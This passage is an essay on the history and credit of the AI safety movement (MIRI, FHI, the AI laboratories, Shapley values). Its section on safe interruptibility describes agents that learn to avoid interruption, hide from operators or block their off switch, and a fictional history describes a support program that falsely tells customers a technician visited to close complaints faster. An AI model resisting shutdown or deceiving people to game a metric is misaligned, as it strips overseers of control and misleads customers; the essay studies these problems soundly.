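Amodei thought the Microsoft deal had made OpenAI too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei and others at OpenAI asked the board to remove Altman and left after the attempt failed. About 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021, intending to build AI under the tight controls that effective altruists favored. Tallinn led its first funding round. Within about two years Anthropic had accepted large investments from Amazon and Google, so it too came to depend on big technology companies.

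Anthropic was not a product of either institute. Amodei had doubted SIAI's concepts, and any employee of a company that was changing its mission might have shared his complaint about OpenAI. But he had spent a decade among people who took the danger seriously, many of them because of SIAI or FHI. That probably made it easier to find colleagues who would leave with him and investors who would fund the new company.

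### From utility indifference to safe interruptibility

FHI's best-documented influence on a laboratory is its technical work on the off-switch problem. That work began with an Oxford report and led six years later to a paper written with a DeepMind researcher.

Stuart Armstrong proposed "utility indifference" in an FHI report in 2010. He imagined people guarding an AI with explosives and a detonator. A clever AI that wanted to misbehave would first disable the explosives. Armstrong's idea was to change the AI's goals so that it didn't care whether the explosives went off, in which case it would have no reason to spend any effort on them. The change works by compensation:

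compensation = value the AI expects if it keeps running − value it expects if someone stops it

With 10 points for finishing its work and 2 for being switched off, a robot would receive 8 extra points at every shutdown.

*Corrigibility*, the 2015 paper that Armstrong wrote with three MIRI researchers, showed why this isn't enough. An indifferent robot takes the large risks that Burden et al. describe, and it also has no reason to keep its off switch working. It may remove a switch that gets in the way of its task, and it has no reason to put one in any other robot it builds.

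The next paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong, approached the problem through systems that learn by trial and error. Their example was a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the owners give a larger reward for it. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside before it gets wet.

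Suppose that carrying in a box earns 10 points, sorting one earns 6, and an interrupted trip earns nothing. If half the trips outside are interrupted, they average only 5 points, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort. Its owners only meant to protect it from the rain, but their interruptions changed what it learned. In a different setting, the robot might learn to hide from the person who interrupts it or block the button that stops it.

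Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behavior, not as a fact about the task. They called a system safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as well as it would have without interruptions. This has to hold for any rule for interrupting the system and anything the operator makes it do during an interruption. The chance that an interruption takes effect may rise toward 100 percent, but only gradually, because a robot stopped on every rainy trip from the first day might never learn what carrying boxes in the rain was worth.

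Whether a system meets the definition depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate of how good each action is and revise it after every step. They differ in how they value what comes next:

Q-learning: new estimate = reward + value of the best next action

Sarsa: new estimate = reward + value of the next action actually taken

(Both methods also mix in the old estimate and usually count later rewards for a little less.)

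In the warehouse, the robot steps outside and then either carries a box or, if it's raining, goes back in because a person makes it. Q-learning values stepping outside at 10 points because the best action there is to carry a box, even though a person often prevents this. Sarsa values it at 5, the average of what actually happened, because the robot got 10 points half the time and nothing the other half. Q-learning is therefore already safely interruptible, while Sarsa learns to avoid the place where people interrupt the robot. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change fixes Sarsa, which is to use the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had stepped in.

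They also proved that a version of an ideal agent like AIXI could be safely interruptible, at least in worlds without chance events. But these results are about what a system learns from interruptions over a long time. They don't prevent harm before someone interrupts the system, and they don't cover planned interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, for which a useful robot should prepare by putting down whatever it is carrying.

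Both institutes deserve credit for this line of work. Armstrong began it at FHI, three MIRI researchers helped him find the flaws, and DeepMind supplied the setting in which a narrower problem could be solved. The work did not start DeepMind's interest in safety, because by 2016 the company had already hired a safety researcher and bargained for an ethics board. FHI did not need to introduce Orseau to DeepMind either, since Legg had thanked him in his thesis eight years earlier.

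### Seminars, advisers and staff moves

FHI and DeepMind also held joint seminars on AI safety, and researchers moved between them. Jan Leike, for example, wrote his doctorate under Hutter, who had also supervised Legg, and then worked at FHI before joining DeepMind. Sandberg's report shows him back at FHI in January 2018 for a discussion of AI safety. Leike later led alignment work at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024.

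In 2017, Paul Christiano published a paper with Leike, Legg, Amodei and others on teaching an AI from human preferences. A person watched two short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. From many such choices, a program learned to predict what people would like, and the robot then learned to do what the program scored highly. With about 900 choices, the researchers taught the robot to do a backflip, a goal that would be hard to write as a formula. Companies later used a similar method to make chatbots helpful.

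"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) came from researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google, but two of them, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, had earlier been part of the circle around MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The two institutes therefore had some influence on what laboratory safety teams worked on, through people they had helped to train or had argued with.

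Other researchers from both institutes later joined the laboratories. Miles Brundage, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2015, went from FHI to OpenAI in 2018, and Allan Dafoe left FHI's program on AI governance for DeepMind. Evan Hubinger went from MIRI to Anthropic, where he now leads alignment science. DeepMind also named Bostrom an outside adviser to its new ethics unit in 2017.

Most of these appointments followed from priorities that the companies already had. A company hires a safety researcher or appoints Bostrom as an adviser only if it has decided that safety matters, or wants to appear to have decided that. DeepMind had decided this by 2014, and OpenAI said from the start that it had. FHI and MIRI mattered more as sources of people to hire. When DeepMind looked for its first safety researcher in about 2013, even someone who had published on the subject would agree to spend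 only half their time on the job. A few years later, DeepMind could recruit people who had trained for the work at Oxford, in Berkeley or in MIRI's workshops.

People with ties to the early safety movement had one chance to change a laboratory's direction directly, through seats on OpenAI's board, but they couldn't control the company. Karnofsky joined the board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Helen Toner, who had worked with FHI's governance program, joined later. In November 2023 she and other directors tried to remove Altman because they no longer trusted him. Investors and employees threatened to leave with him, and he returned within five days.

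### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Critics say both institutes helped bring about what they feared. People who hear that superintelligence could destroy the world also hear that it is possible and enormously powerful. Some of them decide to build it first, believing it will be safer in their hands. Metz and colleagues call it a paradox that the people who say they worry most about AI are among the most determined to create it. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that every one of the early AI laboratories "began with people saying, we mustn't destroy humanity."

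The strongest evidence for the charge is the sequence of events from SIAI to OpenAI. DeepMind got its first money through SIAI's founder or SIAI's conference. Hassabis's warning moved Musk first to invest in AI and then to try to buy DeepMind. When that failed, Musk and Altman founded OpenAI as a competitor, partly because they distrusted Google. Unhappy OpenAI employees then started Anthropic. People gave safety as a reason for each step, all of which added companies to the race.

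FHI's own researchers had worked out why this would be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down:

score = skill − care

In the model, the team with the highest score wins, and the less care it took, the greater the chance of disaster. A team that expects a close race will take less care, since a cautious team is likely to lose to a careless one. Extra teams can make a disaster more likely. So can hostility between teams, because a team that hates the thought of its rival winning will take more risks to prevent it. More surprisingly, teams also take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are.

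OpenAI's release of ChatGPT fits the model fairly well. According to *Book review*, the company rushed it out in November 2022 because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Until then, the leading companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Hassabis later told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn." Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they wanted more caution, but competition from Anthropic seems to have made OpenAI less careful.

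Even some of the safety research may have sped up AI development. Training models on human preferences made chatbots pleasant and useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of users, which brought in the money to build stronger models. The method also gave companies a practical reason to hire alignment researchers, so its effects on safety and speed are hard to separate.

When Patel put the charge to him in 2023, Legg replied, "I think we have accelerated capabilities," but he thought it was hard to know by how much. DeepMind had not created ImageNet, the collection of labeled pictures that did much to attract investment to the field. It had built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016 and changed some people's minds about AI. But Legg thought much of the progress would have come before long anyway, because researchers often find that someone else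 is about to publish the same idea. He also thought DeepMind had given AGI safety some credibility by employing people to study it and publishing their papers.

Legg had a personal stake in this answer, but some evidence supports it. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid tens of millions of dollars for Hinton and his students in 2012, and they recognized the value of neural networks without help from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Page's enthusiasm for AI owed more to his father, an early AI researcher, than to any warning. Big technology companies would have built powerful AI without the safety movement, though perhaps a few years later and with fewer laboratories that described AGI as their goal.

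The charge is more convincing about the form the race took than about its existence. Mallaby leans toward thinking a race was inevitable. *Book review* disagrees, and points out that Altman and Musk started theirs for reasons that had little to do with China, which AI companies often give as their reason for hurrying. Legg had foreseen part of the difficulty in 2011. He said that too few people were aware of the risk, but that awareness could be "a double edged sword" because companies and governments, once they began to worry, might secretly panic and start an arms race.

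MIRI bears more responsibility than FHI for the founding of the AI laboratories, because it was involved earlier. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first backer in 2010, whereas Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared after Google had bought the company and Musk had become worried about AI. But Altman was reading Bostrom in the months before he proposed OpenAI, so FHI bears some responsibility too. Any credit either institute gets for bringing safety-minded people into the laboratories must take into account that some of those people founded them.

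## Whether it would have happened anyway, and how to divide joint credit

One argument that neither group was decisive is that interest in intelligent machines and their dangers was already widespread when they started. By 2000, introductory philosophy courses discussed whether machines could think, and science fiction was full of robots that turned on their makers. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the steady growth of computing power to predict when machines would overtake people. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came out of this culture, and they were arguing about superintelligence on one of its mailing lists before either had an institute. On this view, other people on the list had read the same books and could have taken up the problem without them.

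On this view, the rest of the explanation is progress in AI. Neural networks improved quickly after 2012, and anyone who watches a machine get better every year may wonder where it will stop. Hinton and Bengio said this progress changed their minds in 2023. Companies also needed alignment methods to make chatbots useful, so they had a commercial reason to hire alignment researchers, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

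This view better explains why people would worry about AI than why they would organize to address it. Wiener and Good had published the main worries by 1965, yet nobody founded an organization to work on them for another 35 years. Supporters can reply that AI was improving too slowly for anyone to bother. That is a reasonable argument that the cause needed progress in AI, but it doesn't show that progress alone would have produced it.

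### AI without Yudkowsky or Bostrom

People who have debated online what AI would look like without the two men fall into two camps. One expects that the world in 2025 would have been much like ours, with different companies in the lead and progress perhaps six months to a year behind. This camp argues that Yudkowsky introduced founders to investors, but many of them were already looking for each other, so other pairs would have met. It also argues that researchers would still have wanted to beat people at Go and build better chatbots.

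The other camp thinks this underrates the founders of the AI laboratories. One of its members wrote an imaginary history with no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In it, engineers still invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, to improve machine translation. But nobody talks about general intelligence, and cloud companies sell language models much as they sell storage.

In this imaginary history, a telephone company in 2025 measures its customer service program by how fast it closes complaints. The program learns to tell customers that a technician has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologizes, and the industry adds more monitoring screens. Engineers fix such failures one at a time and never treat them as a warning about more capable systems. Companies start building very large models late, when chips are better and more plentiful, so the last stage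 of progress is faster than in our world. By the time people see safety as urgent, in 2028, they have already handed much of the economy to programs they don't understand.

The story is fiction and proves nothing, as its author admits. But it shows how a company could do much of what engineers now call alignment without anyone worrying about superintelligence. Many capable people in the real world still regard a model's mistakes as ordinary bugs, even after years of hearing arguments that they are not.

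The second camp also argues that technologies don't always arrive as soon as they are possible, since solar power languished for about two decades after the 1970s. Solar power is a poor comparison for AI, because large companies were already bidding against one another for neural network researchers in 2012.

Both camps think less alignment work would have been done without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so the claim that it would all have happened anyway is much stronger for AI itself than for alignment. It is hard to estimate how much less, because few people discovered the problem independently. Legg and Russell are among the best candidates for independent discovery, but both had read Yudkowsky before they did most of their public campaigning.

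### Donors and ideology

Some critics say money was responsible. The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), that effective altruism grew rapidly because of "an influx of cash from tech billionaires." The main donors were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to estimates Hao cites, the movement's funding for AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years.

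These figures show that money made the cause much bigger, but alignment was already a recognized cause by 2017. Hao also attributes the boom to the large jump in capability from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3, which made the danger seem more urgent. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Many people in the technology industry then dropped the effective altruist label, but Hao finds that the movement's networks, vocabulary and concern about AI survived.

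Adam Becker, a science journalist, tries to explain why these ideas appealed to the rich. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that technology billionaires have adopted a philosophy that convinces them of a "happy alignment" between their own interests and humanity's. Publishers Weekly reports his view that longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, lends an "unearned moral veneer" to profitable ventures. An Effective Altruism Forum review with the same title as his book, *More Everything Forever*, complains that he says little about the movement's gifts for malaria nets and direct payments to the poor. Becker's explanation doesn't easily account for those gifts, because they do nothing for a donor's AI company.

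In a 2024 paper, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, traced seven overlapping outlooks, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They call these outlooks TESCREAL, an acronym they coined. Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarizes their claim that billionaires including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz have put tens of billions of dollars into them. Gebru and Torres also argue that companies call themselves "AI safety" organizations to avoid answering for the harm their products already do.

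At a public discussion transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said the ideology suits billionaires because "you're not telling them that they shouldn't be billionaires." In her account, they are asked to save humanity and can then dismiss the people they exploit as a small concern. If Gebru and Torres are right, it hardly matters whether MIRI or FHI did more, because both belonged to one movement with many of the same donors.

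But Gebru and Torres were mainly trying to explain the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their paper on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* by asking how AGI became "a dominant goal in AI." An ideology could explain why some people want to build AGI without explaining why others want to stop them.

Ozy Brennan presses this point in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres. Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders find strange. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Torres and Gebru put in the same bundle, thinks delay will cost lives. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and agree on little else. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, and that people who expect AI to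 threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. Brennan also points out that every social movement raises money and courts influential people.

The timing is a bigger problem for the donor explanation. Hao dates the partnership between GiveWell and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation to 2011, but Karnofsky spent the next few years unconvinced that alignment deserved their money, so somebody still had to make the case for it. Torres recalls that members of the movement struggled to persuade Hinton and Bengio, and Gebru agrees that Bengio "was not in that bundle." Hinton and Bengio took up the cause publicly in 2023, after FTX had collapsed.

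The donor explanation fits the founding of FHI better. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for the institute. According to FHI legend, the university sat Martin next to Bostrom at dinner and Martin was "blown away." In that story, FHI needed Martin's money, but Bostrom's conversation won it, so it is hard to say how much credit each man deserves.

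### Counterfactual impact

The usual way to measure someone's contribution is to ask what would have happened without it:

counterfactual impact = what happened − what would have happened without the contributor

Asking what would have happened without someone works well when that person acted alone, but it can fail when several people are involved. Sempere's essay *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of saving a life with malaria nets. It takes a charity to hand out the nets, a researcher to recommend the charity, a philosopher to popularize giving and a donor to pay $5,000. If any one of them were missing, the person would die, so each has a counterfactual impact of one life. Their impacts add up to four lives, although together they saved only one.

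The total credit can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero, and the two impacts add up to zero, as if nobody had invented calculus.

An invented example shows how this applies to MIRI and FHI. Suppose we could score the strength of the alignment cause in 2017, and it would have scored 2 with MIRI alone, 3 with FHI alone, and 10 with both. They achieve more together because each helps the other. Yudkowsky's readers, for example, are ready to act when Bostrom's book comes out, and the book makes their concern respectable.

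MIRI's counterfactual impact is 10 − 3 = 7, and FHI's is 10 − 2 = 8. These add up to 15, although there are only 10 points to share. Admirers of either organization could truthfully say that most of the cause would not exist without it.

### The Shapley value

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as an unbiased measure of what that player can be expected to add "to a coalition formed at random." Imagine the contributors joining one at a time. Each gets credit for however much the total rises when they join, and the Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order:

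Shapley value = sum, over all orders, of (total after joining − total before joining) ÷ number of orders

Two contributors can join in two orders. If MIRI joins first, it adds 2 points and FHI adds 8. If FHI joins first, it adds 3 points and MIRI adds 7.

MIRI: (2 + 7) ÷ 2 = 4.5

FHI: (3 + 8) ÷ 2 = 5.5

These shares add up to 10. The method also gives nothing to anyone who never makes a difference and equal shares to interchangeable contributors, so Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus.

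Now suppose progress in AI was also necessary. Without it, nobody takes the danger seriously and the score is zero, whatever MIRI and FHI do. Progress alone also scores zero, because nobody has raised the alarm. Three contributors can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | MIRI adds | FHI adds | AI progress adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, FHI, progress | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| FHI, MIRI, progress | 0 | 0 | 10 |
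| MIRI, progress, FHI | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| FHI, progress, MIRI | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Progress, MIRI, FHI | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Progress, FHI, MIRI | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Average (rounded) | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

AI progress now gets the largest share, although it achieves nothing by itself. MIRI and FHI each get about two-fifths less credit than before, even though their work is the same. Someone who agrees with Hao might add rich donors as a fourth necessary contributor. MIRI would then get about 1.9 points, FHI about 2.3, and AI progress and the donors about 2.9 each.

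The shares also depend on who counts as a single contributor. If MIRI and FHI are one movement, as Gebru and Torres suggest, the movement and AI progress get 5 points each. The two institutes had about 5.8 points between them when they were counted separately. Sempere gives an example in which a charity's reminders lead another 500,000 people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary.

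### Where real numbers would come from

The formula can't settle the argument, because it needs scores for worlds that never existed. Someone who thinks neither group mattered much might say that AI progress alone would have scored 8 and that each institute added one point. The formula would then give AI progress 9 of the 10 points, and MIRI and FHI half a point each.

The score for MIRI working alone depends on whether donors and scientists would have acted without *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky's leaning toward the cause before the book came out suggests a higher score, but he had known MIRI's argument for seven years without funding it, which suggests a lower one.

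FHI's share of the credit depends on what Bostrom would have written if Yudkowsky had never taken up the subject. Bostrom saw in 1998 that a superintelligence might be wicked, so he would probably have written something about the danger. But he drew on Yudkowsky's work and on long discussions with SIAI's researchers, and some of his first readers came from LessWrong, so we can't know what FHI would have done without them.

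The score for progress alone is perhaps the hardest to estimate, because Hinton and Bengio had been hearing the argument about superintelligence for years by the time ChatGPT appeared. Without that argument, they might have worried mainly about ChatGPT's effect on jobs or propaganda.

People also disagree about how much credit there is to divide. If warnings about AI helped start the race to build it, some of the harm from that race should be counted against the good the warnings did. Anyone who thinks the harm outweighs the good would be dividing blame between MIRI and FHI instead of credit.

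Some effective altruists are very confident in Shapley values. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls them the "indisputably correct" way to think about value created by cooperation. Critics reply that they can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a donor with $5,000 can pay for a project that saves three lives, which someone else will almost certainly fund anyway, or for one that saves a single life and has no other backer. Paying for the second project saves an extra person, even though a share of the credit for three lives sounds better. This is a good reason to use counterfactual impact when deciding what to fund next, but a weaker objection to using Shapley values to divide credit for something that has already happened.

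### Could someone else have done it?

In Sempere's example, an organization creates a job that will produce 100 units of good, and three people could do it equally well. None of the three has any counterfactual impact, because either of the others could step in. Their Shapley values still give them about 8 units of credit each, and the organization gets 75 for creating the job.

Yudkowsky had few potential replacements in 2001. Hibbard's book came out the next year, but he did not build an organization or a large following. Bostrom had more potential replacements by 2014, when Barrat's book was already out, Russell was speaking in public and FLI was getting started. Bostrom was therefore probably easier to replace in publicizing the danger than in writing a long, careful book that AI researchers felt they had to answer.

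A replacement may also arrive late, in which case the original person deserves credit for the time saved. If someone else would have founded a similar organization in 2005, SIAI gained five years by starting early, but it spent the first few of them hoping to speed up AI. Losing the years from 2006 to 2009, when Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, would have set the cause back more. Even a year or two of delay to Bostrom's book could have mattered too, because AI was advancing quickly by 2014 and Musk and Altman were about to found OpenAI.

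The same reasoning applies to harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, when one copy is enough to do all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have caused it anyway, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the blame. MIRI's defenders could say that DeepMind would have found another investor if Yudkowsky hadn't introduced Hassabis to Thiel. That may reduce Yudkowsky's share of responsibility for the race, but it doesn't remove it. If they make this argument, they also can't consistently treat him as irreplaceable in recruiting safety researchers.

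### The first advocate and the one who tips opinion

People tend to credit whoever acts last, but the Shapley value divides credit the same way in either order. Sempere describes a government that builds vaccination clinics that hardly anyone visits until a charity sends out reminders. The charity seems to deserve all the credit. If the charity had been ready first and was waiting for the clinics, the government would seem to deserve the credit, although each would have done exactly the same work as before.

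By this reasoning, SIAI gets no extra credit just for being first, and Bostrom gets none just because attention and money increased soon after his book. Taking up an unpopular cause is still admirable. Yudkowsky put up with years of ridicule when he had little prospect of success, and that took more nerve than joining in 2015. But this is a judgment about his character, and we learn little from it about how much difference he made.

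The order in which advocates appear matters if an early one changes the audience for a later one. MIRI gave Bostrom some readers who already understood the problem, but its plan to build a superintelligence put off people like Karnofsky. Some of the resistance that Bostrom's book overcame may have been resistance to MIRI.

People can also easily give too much credit to the person who tips opinion. Suppose scientists will speak up about a danger only after ten respected people have done so. The tenth person seems to have persuaded everyone who follows, but would have persuaded no one without the other nine. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Musk all spoke publicly about AI in 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out. Bostrom was also lucky with his timing. He had an early manuscript in January 2011, before the advances in neural networks that surprised many researchers. If he had published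 it then, they might have ignored him as they had ignored Yudkowsky.
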